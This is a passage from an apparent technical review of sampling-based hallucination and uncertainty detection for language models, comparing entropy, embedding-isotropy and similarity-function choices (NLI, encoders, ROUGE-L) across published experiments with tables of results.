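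The experiments covered only questions with both right and wrong answers in the sample. Over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, choosing by suspicion reduced the share of wrong answers by 9.2 percentage points on average. Choosing by degree alone reduced it by 8.8 points, so the two extra signs added little. The reduction was largest on K-QA, at about 20 points.

All these signs fail when most of the sample is wrong. When more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, the right ones tended to be the outliers, so low suspicion pointed to an error. In about half of the cases where the default answer was wrong, the sample contained no right answer to choose.

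### Semantic isotropy

For answers of several paragraphs, Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2026), in *Embedding Trust*, measure how evenly the embeddings spread over the directions of the sphere. They call a set of answers semantically isotropic if every pair of embeddings is at right angles, and score how close a set comes to this by

$$\mathcal I=\frac{\mathrm{VNE}(K/n)}{\ln n}$$

where $K$ is the matrix of cosines. This is the von Neumann entropy from kernel language entropy, applied to embeddings and divided by its maximum. It needs no bandwidth, and duplicates cause no infinite values. The score is 0 if all the embeddings point the same way and 1 if the set is isotropic. The near case scores 0.23 and the far case 0.50.

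Sets of ten answers show how the geometric scores differ. Semantic Volume uses $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ here.

| Ten answers | Mean squared distance | Mean distance | Semantic Volume | Isotropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine identical, one unrelated | 0.18 | 0.25 | −108.3 | 0.14 |
| Two unrelated groups of five identical answers | 0.50 | 0.71 | −107.3 | 0.30 |
| All different, every pair with cosine 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.42 | −12.4 | 0.38 |
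| All unrelated | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

Both radius scores rate the split between two groups as more uncertain than ten similar answers, while volume and isotropy do the opposite. Volume and isotropy respond to the number of directions in which answers differ, even if each difference is small. This is a drawback for short answers with many paraphrases, but it may be an advantage for long answers, in which a model can get many separate details wrong.

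The number of samples also affects the scores. An even split between two unrelated answers has an isotropy of 0.50 with four samples but 0.23 with twenty, because the denominator grows while the entropy stays at $\ln 2$. Semantic Volume falls with nearly every added answer, since each one multiplies the determinant by its squared distance from the span of the others, which is at most 1. The mean distances for an even split do not change with the number of samples.

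### Predicting the accuracy of long answers

Bhardwaj and colleagues asked models to write roughly 500 words on each of 1,000 TriviaQA topics, 182 people and 509 books, and sampled 10 to 20 responses per topic. GPT-4.1 Mini then split each response into segments and marked each one true or false against a reference text. In checks with several stronger models, 76% to 91% of the labels matched the majority vote.

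A long response is usually partly right, so instead of using AUROC as the main metric, they fit a line that predicts a topic's average share of true segments from its isotropy. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation between topics that the line explains. The table uses one of their encoders, Nomic v1. LUQ-Atomic compares responses claim by claim, and the degree method uses an NLI model.

| Topics and model | Isotropy | LUQ-Atomic | Degree | Semantic entropy |
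|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA, Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| People, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| People, Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| People, GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Books, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Books, Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

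Isotropy did best in every row, though the figures vary with the encoder. When FactScore, an established method that checks individual facts, replaced the paper's own labels, isotropy's $R^2$ for people rose to between 0.55 and 0.74. In detecting topics where at most half of the segments were true, it reached an AUROC of about 0.90 for people with Llama and 0.95 for books with Phi. Six to eight responses were nearly as informative as ten.

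The gain seems to come more from the embeddings than from the entropy formula. In a test with Phi on TriviaQA topics, Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the von Neumann entropy with other summaries of the same cosine matrix. Averaged over eight encoders, $R^2$ was 0.31 for the entropy, 0.30 for the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared cosines) and 0.29 for the log-determinant. Long responses are almost never identical, so duplicates rarely cause the determinant problems.

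NLI models, by contrast, work poorly on texts of this length. Bhardwaj and colleagues could not get meaningful results from kernel language entropy because the calculation was numerically unstable. The NLI comparisons are also slow. For 20 responses, LUQ-Atomic took about 302 seconds on one GPU, while isotropy took 1.8 seconds.

The weak result for GPT-4.1 Mini on TriviaQA topics points to a limit of measuring whole responses by their embeddings. Mini's isotropy scores were lower and closer together than those of the other models, and GPT-4.1 rated Mini's writing as more polished and consistently structured even on topics where most of its facts were wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that a uniform style can keep the embeddings of responses close even when their facts differ.

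## Choosing the similarity function: entailment models, embeddings and word overlap

All the measures described so far need a function that compares two answers, and researchers have used NLI models, sentence encoders and counts of shared words. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the entropy in their isotropy score with other summaries of the same cosine matrix, the results hardly changed. Changing the encoder had a much larger effect.

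### What each function compares

An NLI model processes two answers together, so a single word that turns agreement into contradiction can change its output. An embedding model processes each answer separately and has to represent it as a single vector before the two can be compared. Word overlap measures need no model. ROUGE-L, for example, relates the length of the longest shared subsequence of words to the lengths of the two answers.

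| | NLI model | Sentence encoder | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | both answers together | one answer at a time | both strings |
| Symmetric | no | yes | yes, as an F-score |
| Takes the question into account | if it precedes both answers | if it precedes each answer | no |
| Model passes for 10 answers | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Model passes for 50 answers | 2,450 | 50 | 0 |

A bare answer such as "1931" gives an encoder little context, so several methods put the question before each answer. But the texts then share most of their words, which probably raises their similarities and reduces each answer's influence on its vector.

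NLI models are asymmetric, so they can show that one answer is a more specific version of another. For example, "1931" entails "the early 1930s", but not the reverse. Cosine similarity cannot express this because it is symmetric. Sankalpana and colleagues count the asymmetry of NLI models as a drawback, because methods have to combine the two directions.

Word overlap fails on the bridge example from the first section. "1931" and "the early 1930s" share no words and score 0, while "in 1931" and "in 1874" share "in" and score 0.5. With ROUGE-L similarities, the average dissimilarity is 0.58 in the near case and 0.52 in the far case, so the set of contradictory dates looks more certain.

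The speed advantage of embeddings over NLI models grows with the number of sampled answers. In *SINdex*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025) grouped 200 answers per question about 60 times faster with embeddings than with an NLI model.

### Swapping entailment for embeddings in one pipeline

Most experiments that compare embeddings with NLI also change the formula. Sankalpana and colleagues come closer to a controlled test with Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE), which keeps the pipeline of kernel language entropy and replaces the edge weights of its graph:

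1. Convert each answer to lower case, remove its punctuation and put the question in front.
2. Embed all the answers in one batch with BGE, a general-purpose encoder.
3. Give the edge between answers $i$ and $j$ the weight $w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)$, where $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$ and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth.
4. Compute the heat kernel with $t=0.3$ and take the von Neumann entropy, as before.

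The weight is the RBF kernel with $\gamma=1/(2\sigma^2)$. The evaluation used 400 questions from each of five datasets and three 7-billion-parameter models (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral), each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The table shows AUROCs averaged over these six models.

| Dataset | NLI graph | Embedding graph |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Natural Questions | 0.74 | 0.77 |
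| SQuAD | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| BioASQ | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The embedding graph did better than the NLI graph with every model on the first four datasets. On SVAMP it tied with the NLI graph for one model and did worse for the other five. It also trailed semantic entropy there with all six models, by 0.007 to 0.037. Each figure has a reported uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.04, so no single gap is strong evidence. Six gaps in the same direction suggest that the embedding graph has a real weakness with numbers, although all the models answered questions from the same dataset.

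The comparison is confounded by a difference in edge weights. Edges in the NLI graph can weigh up to 2, but the RBF edges in the embedding graph cannot exceed 1, and heat flows half as fast along an edge half as heavy. Keeping $t$ at 0.3 therefore amounts to halving the diffusion time for the embedding graph. Ten identical answers score 1.30 with the embedding graph and 0.15 with the standard NLI graph, out of a maximum of 2.30.

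The NLI version may also have been a weak baseline. It trailed semantic entropy by 0.06 on SQuAD, whereas Nikitin and colleagues found that it beat semantic entropy on that dataset with both of their largest instruction-tuned models. Sankalpana and colleagues say their NLI graph has edges only where the model detects entailment, but the standard method also gives weight to neutral pairs. If they built their baseline as described, part of the advantage of embeddings comes from the missing edges.

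### The best bandwidth is close to a hard cut-off

For embeddings of length 1, the edge weight simplifies to $\exp\left(-(1-\cos\theta)/\sigma^2\right)$. Sankalpana and colleagues tried seven bandwidths from 0.1 to 0.7, and 0.1 gave the best average AUROC for all six models.

| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | Weight at cosine 0.99 | At 0.95 | At 0.90 | AUROC, Falcon 7B | AUROC, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
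| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.732 | 0.769 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.707 | 0.751 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.705 | 0.750 |

At the best setting, two answers with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are treated as almost unrelated. Only pairs above about 0.97 count as even slightly alike, which is close to a hard partition. Walha and colleagues also came close to a hard partition when they raised $\gamma$ to 100 for one of their datasets, which corresponds to a bandwidth of 0.07.

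The NLI graph averaged 0.767 over the same 30 combinations of model and dataset. The embedding graph is therefore clearly better only at 0.1, about equal at 0.2 and worse from 0.3 upwards.

Grading may add little, with the score working best as a test of whether two answers are the same. Alternatively, BGE may place all answers to a question close together, so that the useful differences lie in a narrow range of similarities near 1, which a small bandwidth spreads out. The bandwidths tried don't show which explanation is right. Since the smallest one worked best, an even smaller one might do better. As the bandwidth approaches zero, only answers that are identical after cleaning would keep their edges, and the score would depend only on how often each string occurs.

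Sankalpana and colleagues evaluated the parameter grid on the same datasets they used for the final comparison. The curve is smooth and 0.1 scores best for every model, so that choice is probably not due to chance. But they tuned a parameter for the embedding graph and left the NLI graph at its default, which biases the comparison towards embeddings.

### Where entailment and cosine disagree

Strict two-way entailment rejects many pairs that a reader would accept. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, give three examples in which an NLI model found no equivalence but the embeddings were close:

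- Two answers about the function of mitochondria, one of which adds "in the body", have a cosine of 0.974.
- Two answers about what mammals have in common, one of which adds humans and dogs as examples, have a cosine of 0.927.
- Two descriptions of heating ice, which mention melting and boiling in a different order, have a cosine of 0.893.

These pairs show how entailment goes wrong, but each consists of two compatible answers, so they cannot show whether cosine also scores incompatible answers as similar. Hoche and colleagues found that changing the key fact in a correct answer left an average cosine of 0.91. A threshold low enough to accept the two answers about ice would also accept the typical altered answer. The encoders differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the overlap is worrying. A narrow kernel doesn't help, because at a bandwidth of 0.1 the pair about ice would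 get a weight of 0.00002 and count as a disagreement, as it did with the NLI model.

Grewal and colleagues measure uncertainty as one minus the average cosine similarity between different answers. This ranks questions in the same order as predictive kernel entropy with a cosine kernel. They drew five answers per question at a temperature of 0.5 from three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their score matched or beat semantic entropy in AUROC on all three question sets.

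For one set of real search questions, they also report how each score did at its best threshold, the one with the largest gap between the shares of right and wrong answers accepted. Averaged over the three models, the embedding-based cosine score accepted 76% of right answers and 27% of wrong ones, while semantic entropy accepted 63% and 19%. Which score is better therefore depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one.

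### Numbers and negation

Numbers are a hard case for encoders because changing one digit leaves nearly all the text the same. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 synthetic finance questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives Alice a 20% stake and the other gives her 5%. An encoder passes if it places the question closer to the answer that meets the condition.

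Thirteen encoders averaged 54% correct, where guessing would give 50%. Encoders built on large language models reached 56% and older, smaller ones 51%. Accuracy also depended on the number's format. It was 62% on decimals such as 0.8 and exactly 50% on four-digit integers, which have the same form as years. MiniLM, a small encoder that Abdaljalil and colleagues use in SINdex, scored between 49% and 53% in all 18 formats that Deng and colleagues tried.

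*TabEmbed* (2026) reports a similar failure in a newer encoder. For conditions such as "Revenue greater than 500", Qwen3-Embedding's similarity scores for values often had almost no correlation with whether the values met the condition. An encoder trained on tables did much better, so training is part of the problem.

Both tests require more of an encoder than measuring spread does. To detect that a model is unsure between 1931 and 1874, an encoder only has to place the two dates apart, not represent which is later. The altered answers of Hoche and colleagues test this separation more directly, and so does SVAMP. The evidence from SVAMP conflicts: EGKE trailed semantic entropy, but Nguyen, Gupta and Le found that their radius scores, which also rely on embeddings, beat semantic entropy by about 0.06.

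How EGKE prepares the text could explain some of that. It puts the whole question in front of the answer, and an arithmetic word problem is long compared with its numerical answer. Two different answers might then have a cosine similarity above 0.99 and count as partly the same even at the narrowest bandwidth. Removing punctuation could also hide differences between answers, because it turns 12.5 into 125.

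Negation causes similar errors. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) uses a simple test of whether encoders capture negation, comparing one sentence with two others, one of which should be much more similar to it. Most of the general-purpose encoders failed. NLI models should have an advantage because they are trained to detect contradiction.

None of these tests swaps the roles of two names. Word overlap has a problem with such swaps, because "Alice hired Bob" and "Bob hired Alice" contain the same words. A word-level F1 score gives the pair a perfect 1, while ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account, gives it 0.33.

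### Word overlap and its labels

Word overlap does surprisingly well given these weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues ran SNNE with three similarity functions on summaries and translations by Phi-3-mini. The encoder had 7 billion parameters and ranked first on a standard embedding benchmark, and the NLI model was the DeBERTa they also used for semantic entropy. The table shows the PRR for each function under two measures of output quality.

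| Task and quality measure | Embeddings | NLI | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Summaries, BERTScore | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Translations, ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Translations, BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

ROUGE-L was best or tied for best in every row. Its lead over embeddings was within the reported uncertainty of 0.01 to 0.02 on translations but clearly larger on summaries.

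The rows where ROUGE-L also measures quality are partly circular, since unusual wording makes an output look both uncertain and bad. If circularity fully explained the lead on summaries, the lead should vanish when BERTScore measures quality instead, but it grows from 0.04 to 0.07 in absolute terms. This is good but incomplete evidence against simple circularity, because BERTScore also compares texts word by word and gives higher scores to outputs that reuse the reference's wording. Human ratings of quality would settle whether circularity explains the lead.

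Nguyen and colleagues report no such comparison of similarity functions for question answering, where the concern is more serious. If the reference is "1931", the answer "The bridge was opened in 1931" has a word-level F1 score of only about 30%, below their cut-off for a correct answer. If a model sometimes answers in a full sentence and sometimes with the bare year, its samples would have low overlap and its answers would often be marked wrong. ROUGE-L would then seem to detect errors when it only detects changes of style. The request for brief answers should make such cases less common.

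### How much the encoder matters

Each embedding model gives a different similarity function. Bhardwaj and colleagues computed isotropy with 13 encoders, and the share of the variation in accuracy that it explained ($R^2$) differed greatly between encoders. The table shows five of the encoders and the NLI-based method LUQ-Atomic.

| Similarity source | TriviaQA topics: Llama 3.1 | Phi 3.5 | GPT-4.1 Mini | People: Llama 3.1 | Books: Llama 3.1 | Phi 3.5 |
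|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic v1 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Gemini | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Mistral (E5) | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| LUQ-Atomic | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The choice of encoder made almost no difference for Llama's responses about people, but it determined whether the method worked at all on TriviaQA topics. Qwen 3 (8B) was the best of the 13 encoders for Llama's responses about books and the worst for its responses on TriviaQA topics, where it had no explanatory power. With GPT-4.1 Mini on TriviaQA topics, ten of the 13 did worse than LUQ-Atomic, so the paper's claim that isotropy beats every baseline with every encoder is too strong.

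An encoder's size is a poor guide to its performance. OpenAI's small and large encoders gave nearly the same results in most settings, and Nomic v1 often beat much larger models. The method of extracting a vector from the model could matter more than size. Bhardwaj and colleagues averaged over all the tokens for Nomic v1 but used only the last token's vector for the other open-weight encoders.

With a general-purpose encoder, a measure of spread can perform near chance on specialist text. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* tested 12 vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about medical images, with ten answers per question. With MiniLM as the encoder, EigenEmbed, the mean squared distance from the centroid, had an average AUROC of 0.51 and was within about 0.03 of chance for ten of the 12 models. A biomedical encoder raised the average to 0.58. A general encoder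 may well place the answer options almost together, since they can differ as little as "mild" and "very severe" forms of the same eye disease.

Medical vocabulary may explain only part of the improvement. The biomedical encoder's name includes several NLI datasets, some of them not medical, and a sentence-similarity benchmark, so it was probably also trained more to distinguish contradictory sentences. General encoders can also work in medicine. EGKE with BGE beat the NLI graph by 0.04 on the written biomedical questions of BioASQ.

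Multiple-choice questions don't need a similarity function, because answers can be grouped exactly by the chosen option. In the same study, semantic entropy with these groups averaged 0.59, slightly above the biomedical embeddings.

### Embeddings can also form hard groups

Embeddings, NLI models and word overlap can each support either graded similarity or hard groups. With embeddings, for example, a cosine threshold sorts the answers into hard groups.

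| Similarity source | Hard groups | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model | semantic entropy | kernel language entropy, semantic density |
| Embeddings | SINdex | EGKE, isotropy |
| Words | groups of identical strings | SNNE with ROUGE-L |

SINdex puts the question in front of each answer, embeds the result with MiniLM and merges groups as long as the average cosine similarity between them is at least 0.95. Abdaljalil and colleagues compare embeddings with an NLI model on six answers to a question about the third planet from the sun. The embeddings sorted the answers into three groups: Earth, Saturn and Mars. The NLI model produced five, partly because "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" entails "The answer is Saturn" but not the reverse. Discrete semantic entropy is 1.01 for the three groups, which have sizes 3, 2 and 1, and 1.56 for the five. Changing only the similarity function therefore raises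 the score by about half, even though both methods assign answers to discrete groups rather than using graded similarities.

The index then multiplies the share $p_i$ of each group by the average cosine $\bar c_i$ within it:

$$\mathrm{SINdex}=-\sum_i p_i\bar c_i\,\ln\left(p_i\bar c_i\right)$$

SINdex's adjustment to the group shares is meant to raise the score when a group is loose. With a single group of ten answers, an average cosine of 0.96 raises the score from 0 to 0.04, but with five groups of two, the same cosine lowers it from 1.61 to 1.58. The proof that looser groups always raise the score fails because the adjusted shares no longer sum to one. The adjustment is minor because the merging rule keeps the average cosine in each group at 0.95 or above, so SINdex is close to discrete semantic entropy computed over different groups.

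Across four models and four datasets, SINdex averaged an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.79 for semantic entropy. If that gain is real, it comes almost entirely from the change of similarity function. However, Abdaljalil and colleagues also used MiniLM to label answers as correct, requiring a cosine above 0.95 with the reference, so the detector and the labels are prone to the same errors. If MiniLM fails to distinguish two names, it will treat wrong answers as consistent and also mark them as correct. This labeling may also explain why MiniLM did better than three other encoders in their tests.

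In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) reran SINdex as a baseline for their own detector and got much lower AUROCs than originally reported. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.82 on TriviaQA, and 0.79 instead of 0.94 on BioASQ. They did not run semantic entropy, so SINdex's lead over it remains unconfirmed.

The threshold must be chosen as carefully as a bandwidth. Abdaljalil and colleagues found that detection improved as they raised it from 0.70 to 0.95 and worsened above that. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) computed semantic entropy in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu using LaBSE, a multilingual encoder. They settled on a threshold of 0.75 after native speakers had checked the groups. Two answers with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would count as the same in their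 system but not in SINdex.

### Matching the function to the answers

For short facts such as names and places, embeddings with a narrow kernel do at least as well as NLI in the closest thing to a controlled test, and they take less compute. The advantage is only 0.01 on TriviaQA and 0.03 on Natural Questions, and it depends on the kernel's bandwidth, so anyone who cannot tune the bandwidth on labeled questions has little reason to switch from NLI.

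Numerical answers are better compared by value. A program can extract the numbers and check whether they are equal or, for a graded similarity, equal within a tolerance. On SVAMP, a simple count of disagreeing samples matched the best radius score.

When answers are full sentences, the main risk with NLI is that harmless extra detail breaks two-way entailment. Giving credit for one-way entailment, as kernel language entropy does, reduces this risk. For one-sentence summaries, ROUGE-L has the best results so far, though they come from a single small model. For responses of several paragraphs, the evidence is strongest for embeddings, provided that the encoder suits the topic.

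Developers working with specialist text should first test the similarity function on a few dozen pairs of answers that an expert has marked as the same or different, to see whether it gives the matching pairs higher scores. MiniLM would probably have failed this test on the clinical images, and the test would have taken far less work than running 12 models.

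## Does graded similarity detect errors better than hard groups?

Papers that introduce a graded measure usually report that it beats semantic entropy. In experiments by other researchers, the advantage is smaller, and kernel language entropy sometimes does worse than semantic entropy. Graded similarity has helped most with full sentences and summaries, while hard groups do about as well with answers of a few words.

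### Kernel language entropy in four experiments

The table compares four experiments by different research groups. Each figure is the AUROC averaged over the models and question-answering datasets. The first row covers only the two largest instruction-tuned models from the original evaluation.

| Experiment | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy (heat kernel) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
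| Nikitin and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.79 | +0.07 |
| Walha and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.78 | +0.02 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| Sankalpana and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.77 | −0.03 |

Kernel language entropy stays between 0.77 and 0.79 across the experiments, while semantic entropy ranges from 0.72 to 0.80. The models and questions differ, so these values are not strictly comparable, but the performance of hard groups seems to vary more than that of the graded score.

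In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the heat kernel tied with discrete semantic entropy for two of six models and trailed it by at most 0.03 for the other four. The mixed kernel, which also uses token probabilities, beat semantic entropy by 0.01 with every model. The AUARC results were slightly more favorable to graded similarity: the heat kernel was within 0.01 of discrete semantic entropy, and the mixed kernel beat semantic entropy by 0.01 to 0.03.

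Walha and colleagues used kernel language entropy and predictive kernel entropy as baselines for their own method. Both graded scores beat semantic entropy with Phi-4 and Llama 4 Maverick on each of two datasets. Seven of the eight margins were between 0.003 and 0.022, and the largest was 0.065, for kernel language entropy with Phi-4 on Natural Questions.

### A near-repeat with a different result

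Sankalpana and colleagues came close to repeating half of the original evaluation by Nikitin and colleagues. They used six of the original 12 models and the same five datasets, drew ten answers at the same temperature, and kept the same diffusion time. Yet kernel language entropy beat semantic entropy in only 6 of the 30 settings. It also beat the discrete form of semantic entropy in only 6, with one tie.

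Which settings happened to be chosen cannot explain this by chance. The original win rate of 72% over 60 settings means about 43 wins and 17 losses. Even if all 17 losses were among these 30 settings, 13 wins would remain, so at least seven settings must have changed from wins to losses.

Most of the deficit comes from SQuAD and BioASQ, where kernel language entropy trailed semantic entropy by 0.06 and 0.04, averaged over the six models. On the other three datasets, it trailed by about 0.01 or less. Model type does not explain the deficit. The originally reported advantage was largest with instruction-tuned models, but here kernel language entropy did better in only 4 of 15 settings with those models and 2 of 15 with base models.

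The graph could be part of the reason, because Sankalpana and colleagues describe one that lacks the original's half weight for neutral labels. Without that weight, the method loses much of the grading that distinguishes it from hard groups. Ten answers that entail each other in only one direction would score 1.30 instead of 0.50. Ten unrelated answers would score 2.30, the same as ten contradictory ones, instead of 1.30.

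The paper's embedding-based version, EGKE, averaged 0.793, against 0.792 for semantic entropy and 0.790 for the discrete form. It beat semantic entropy in 15 of the 30 settings. Replacing the NLI model with an encoder saved computing time, and detection was neither clearly better nor clearly worse than with hard groups.

### Short answers and full sentences

The difference in prompts is another likely cause of the disagreement. Nikitin and colleagues asked for a brief but complete sentence, while Nguyen and colleagues asked for an answer "as briefly as possible". A full sentence leaves more room for details that break two-way entailment, which would hurt semantic entropy in the first experiment but not the second.

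In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues with Phi-3-mini, kernel language entropy trailed discrete semantic entropy by 0.03 in AUROC on short answers. On summaries and email subject lines, it led by 0.56 to 0.37 in PRR when quality was measured with BERTScore, and by 0.21 to 0.14 with ROUGE-L. But length cannot be the only factor, because it led by just 0.01 on translations, which are also full sentences.

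In an independent test, graded measures also detected errors better than hard groups when answers were full sentences. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* used the full-sentence prompt with five instruction-tuned models and three datasets, and GPT-4o mini judged correctness. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each score's rank by AUROC.

| Score | Uses graded similarity | Rank among 11 |
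|---|---|---|
| Continuous count of groups | yes | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy | yes | 1–3 |
| Hybrid count of groups | partly | 1–4 |
| Entropy over strings | no | 3–4 |
| Hybrid discrete semantic entropy | partly | 4–5 |
| SNNE | yes | 6 |
| Semantic entropy, discrete semantic entropy and three other group-based scores | no | 7–11 |

Every graded score ranks above both forms of semantic entropy, but so does the entropy over strings. Comparing meanings therefore does not guarantee an advantage on sentences.

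Hard groups have two weaknesses that grading can address, one at each end of the entropy scale. At the high end, entropy cannot exceed $\ln n$, the value it reaches when all $n$ answers form separate groups. The alphabet-size paper suggests that biomedical sentences often form many groups. On BioASQ, discrete semantic entropy from ten answers typically differed by 1.3 to 1.4 from the entropy of 100 answers, mostly because it was too low. An underestimate of that size makes the effective number of groups about four times too small.

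With hard groups, every question whose answers form a single group gets the lowest score, zero. If this happens for 70% of the questions a model gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, then 21% of all right-wrong pairs are ties, each counted as half a correct pair. A graded score that orders two thirds of these tied pairs correctly gains $0.21\times(2/3-1/2)=0.035$ in AUROC without changing the order of any other pair. Low sampling temperatures make such ties more common, so this may have helped the graded scores of Walha and colleagues, who sampled at a temperature of 0.5.

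### Better estimates from hard groups

Graded similarity should be compared with better entropy estimates from the same hard groups, which might achieve the same gain. Discrete semantic entropy is too low in small samples because it leaves out meanings that have not come up yet. Ecologists have the same problem with unseen species and correct for it using the number of species that appear only once in a sample.

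*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* tried two such corrections: the Good-Turing method, which estimates the total number of groups, and the Chao-Shen method, which adjusts the entropy. The Chao-Shen correction brought the ten-answer estimate closer to the 100-answer entropy in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. But both corrected scores ranked between seventh and eleventh at detecting wrong answers, no better than the uncorrected ones, so a more accurate entropy does not necessarily rank questions better.

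The paper's hybrid scores did outperform semantic entropy. They combine the Good-Turing count with the continuous count of Lin and colleagues, which uses graded entailment probabilities, so the method that improved on hard groups was itself partly graded.

A later experiment was more favorable to hard groups. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) proposes another correction for small samples and compares it with earlier ones on six datasets and five models, from 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. Its correction and four others, all using only the hard groups, had a higher average AUROC than both forms of semantic entropy. The five averages differed by less than 0.001, so the choice among these corrections hardly mattered.

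The three best scores in that experiment were the continuous count (one of the oldest graded scores), the hybrid entropy and a version of SENECA that takes its number of groups from the continuous count. All three use graded entailment and ranked above kernel language entropy. Grading thus appears to help, but the von Neumann entropy, which kernel language entropy computes, does not seem to be the best way to use it.

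### Closeness is not agreement

The main objection to graded similarity is that two answers can be close in meaning and still contradict each other. If the question is what year a bridge opened, "1931" is closer to "1932" than to "1874", but at most one of the three answers can be right.

Suppose a model gives 1931 five times and 1932 five times, and the true date is equally likely to be either. A randomly chosen answer is wrong half the time. With hard groups, the average dissimilarity is 0.5, which matches this error rate. If a graded function gives the two years a similarity of 0.9, the average dissimilarity falls to 0.05. This matches the expected error only if an answer that is one year off counts as 90% correct.

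The right similarity measure therefore depends on how the user will judge the answer. A historian estimating the age of a bridge may accept an error of one year, but an examiner usually will not. Summary quality is a matter of degree, so the distance between summaries relates directly to their quality. When short factual answers are marked right or wrong, distance can help only indirectly, for example if near misses show that the model knows part of the answer.

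The objection applies to the two models that Nikitin and colleagues compare to motivate their method. One model gives answers in closely related groups, including "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace". They consider this model less uncertain because it is fairly confident that both names are good answers. The names are close because both men worked on probability, but that similarity does not make either name more likely to be right if the question asks who proved a particular theorem.

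Similarities based on words or embeddings have no general protection against this. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1932" share four of their five words in order, so their ROUGE-L similarity is 0.8. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "It was 1931" score only 0.25, although they give the same year.

### Can an entailment model prevent this?

Kernel language entropy may avoid this problem because its graph gives contradictory answers an edge weight of zero, so "1931" and "1932" should be as far apart as "1931" and "1874". This works when every pair of conflicting answers gets the right label and no other answer connects them. The table shows tests of both conditions on ten answers, with the default diffusion time of 0.3. Ten agreeing answers would score 0.15.

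| Ten answers | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five "Kolmogorov", five "Laplace", labeled contradictory | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| The same answers, labeled neutral | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Four "1931", four "1932", two "1874" | 1.05 | 1.77 |
| Four "1931", four "1932", two "the early 1930s" | 1.05 | 1.19 |

With correct labels, any two contradictory names would get the same score, so the closeness of the Kolmogorov and Laplace answers makes no difference. The reply then succeeds, but the example no longer shows an advantage over semantic entropy. If the NLI model labels the names neutral, the score falls by more than half. The even split then looks almost as certain as nine matching answers and one contradictory one, which score 0.53.

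A neutral label is plausible when the model sees only two bare names, because neither name is a statement that the other could contradict. Including the question should help, but not every paper does so. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* left it out because the resulting groups were about as good as those from a large language model. On questions whose answers had several meanings, its groups agreed with a human annotator's on 85% of pairs. Confusing neutral and contradictory labels does not change hard groups, since both labels keep two answers apart.

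The last two rows show the effect of an indirect connection. Heat flows through the two vague answers and gives the contradictory years a similarity of 0.28. The total score is lower than for an even split between two contradictory answers, even though eight of the ten answers still name conflicting years. An NLI model reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Distance at equal agreement

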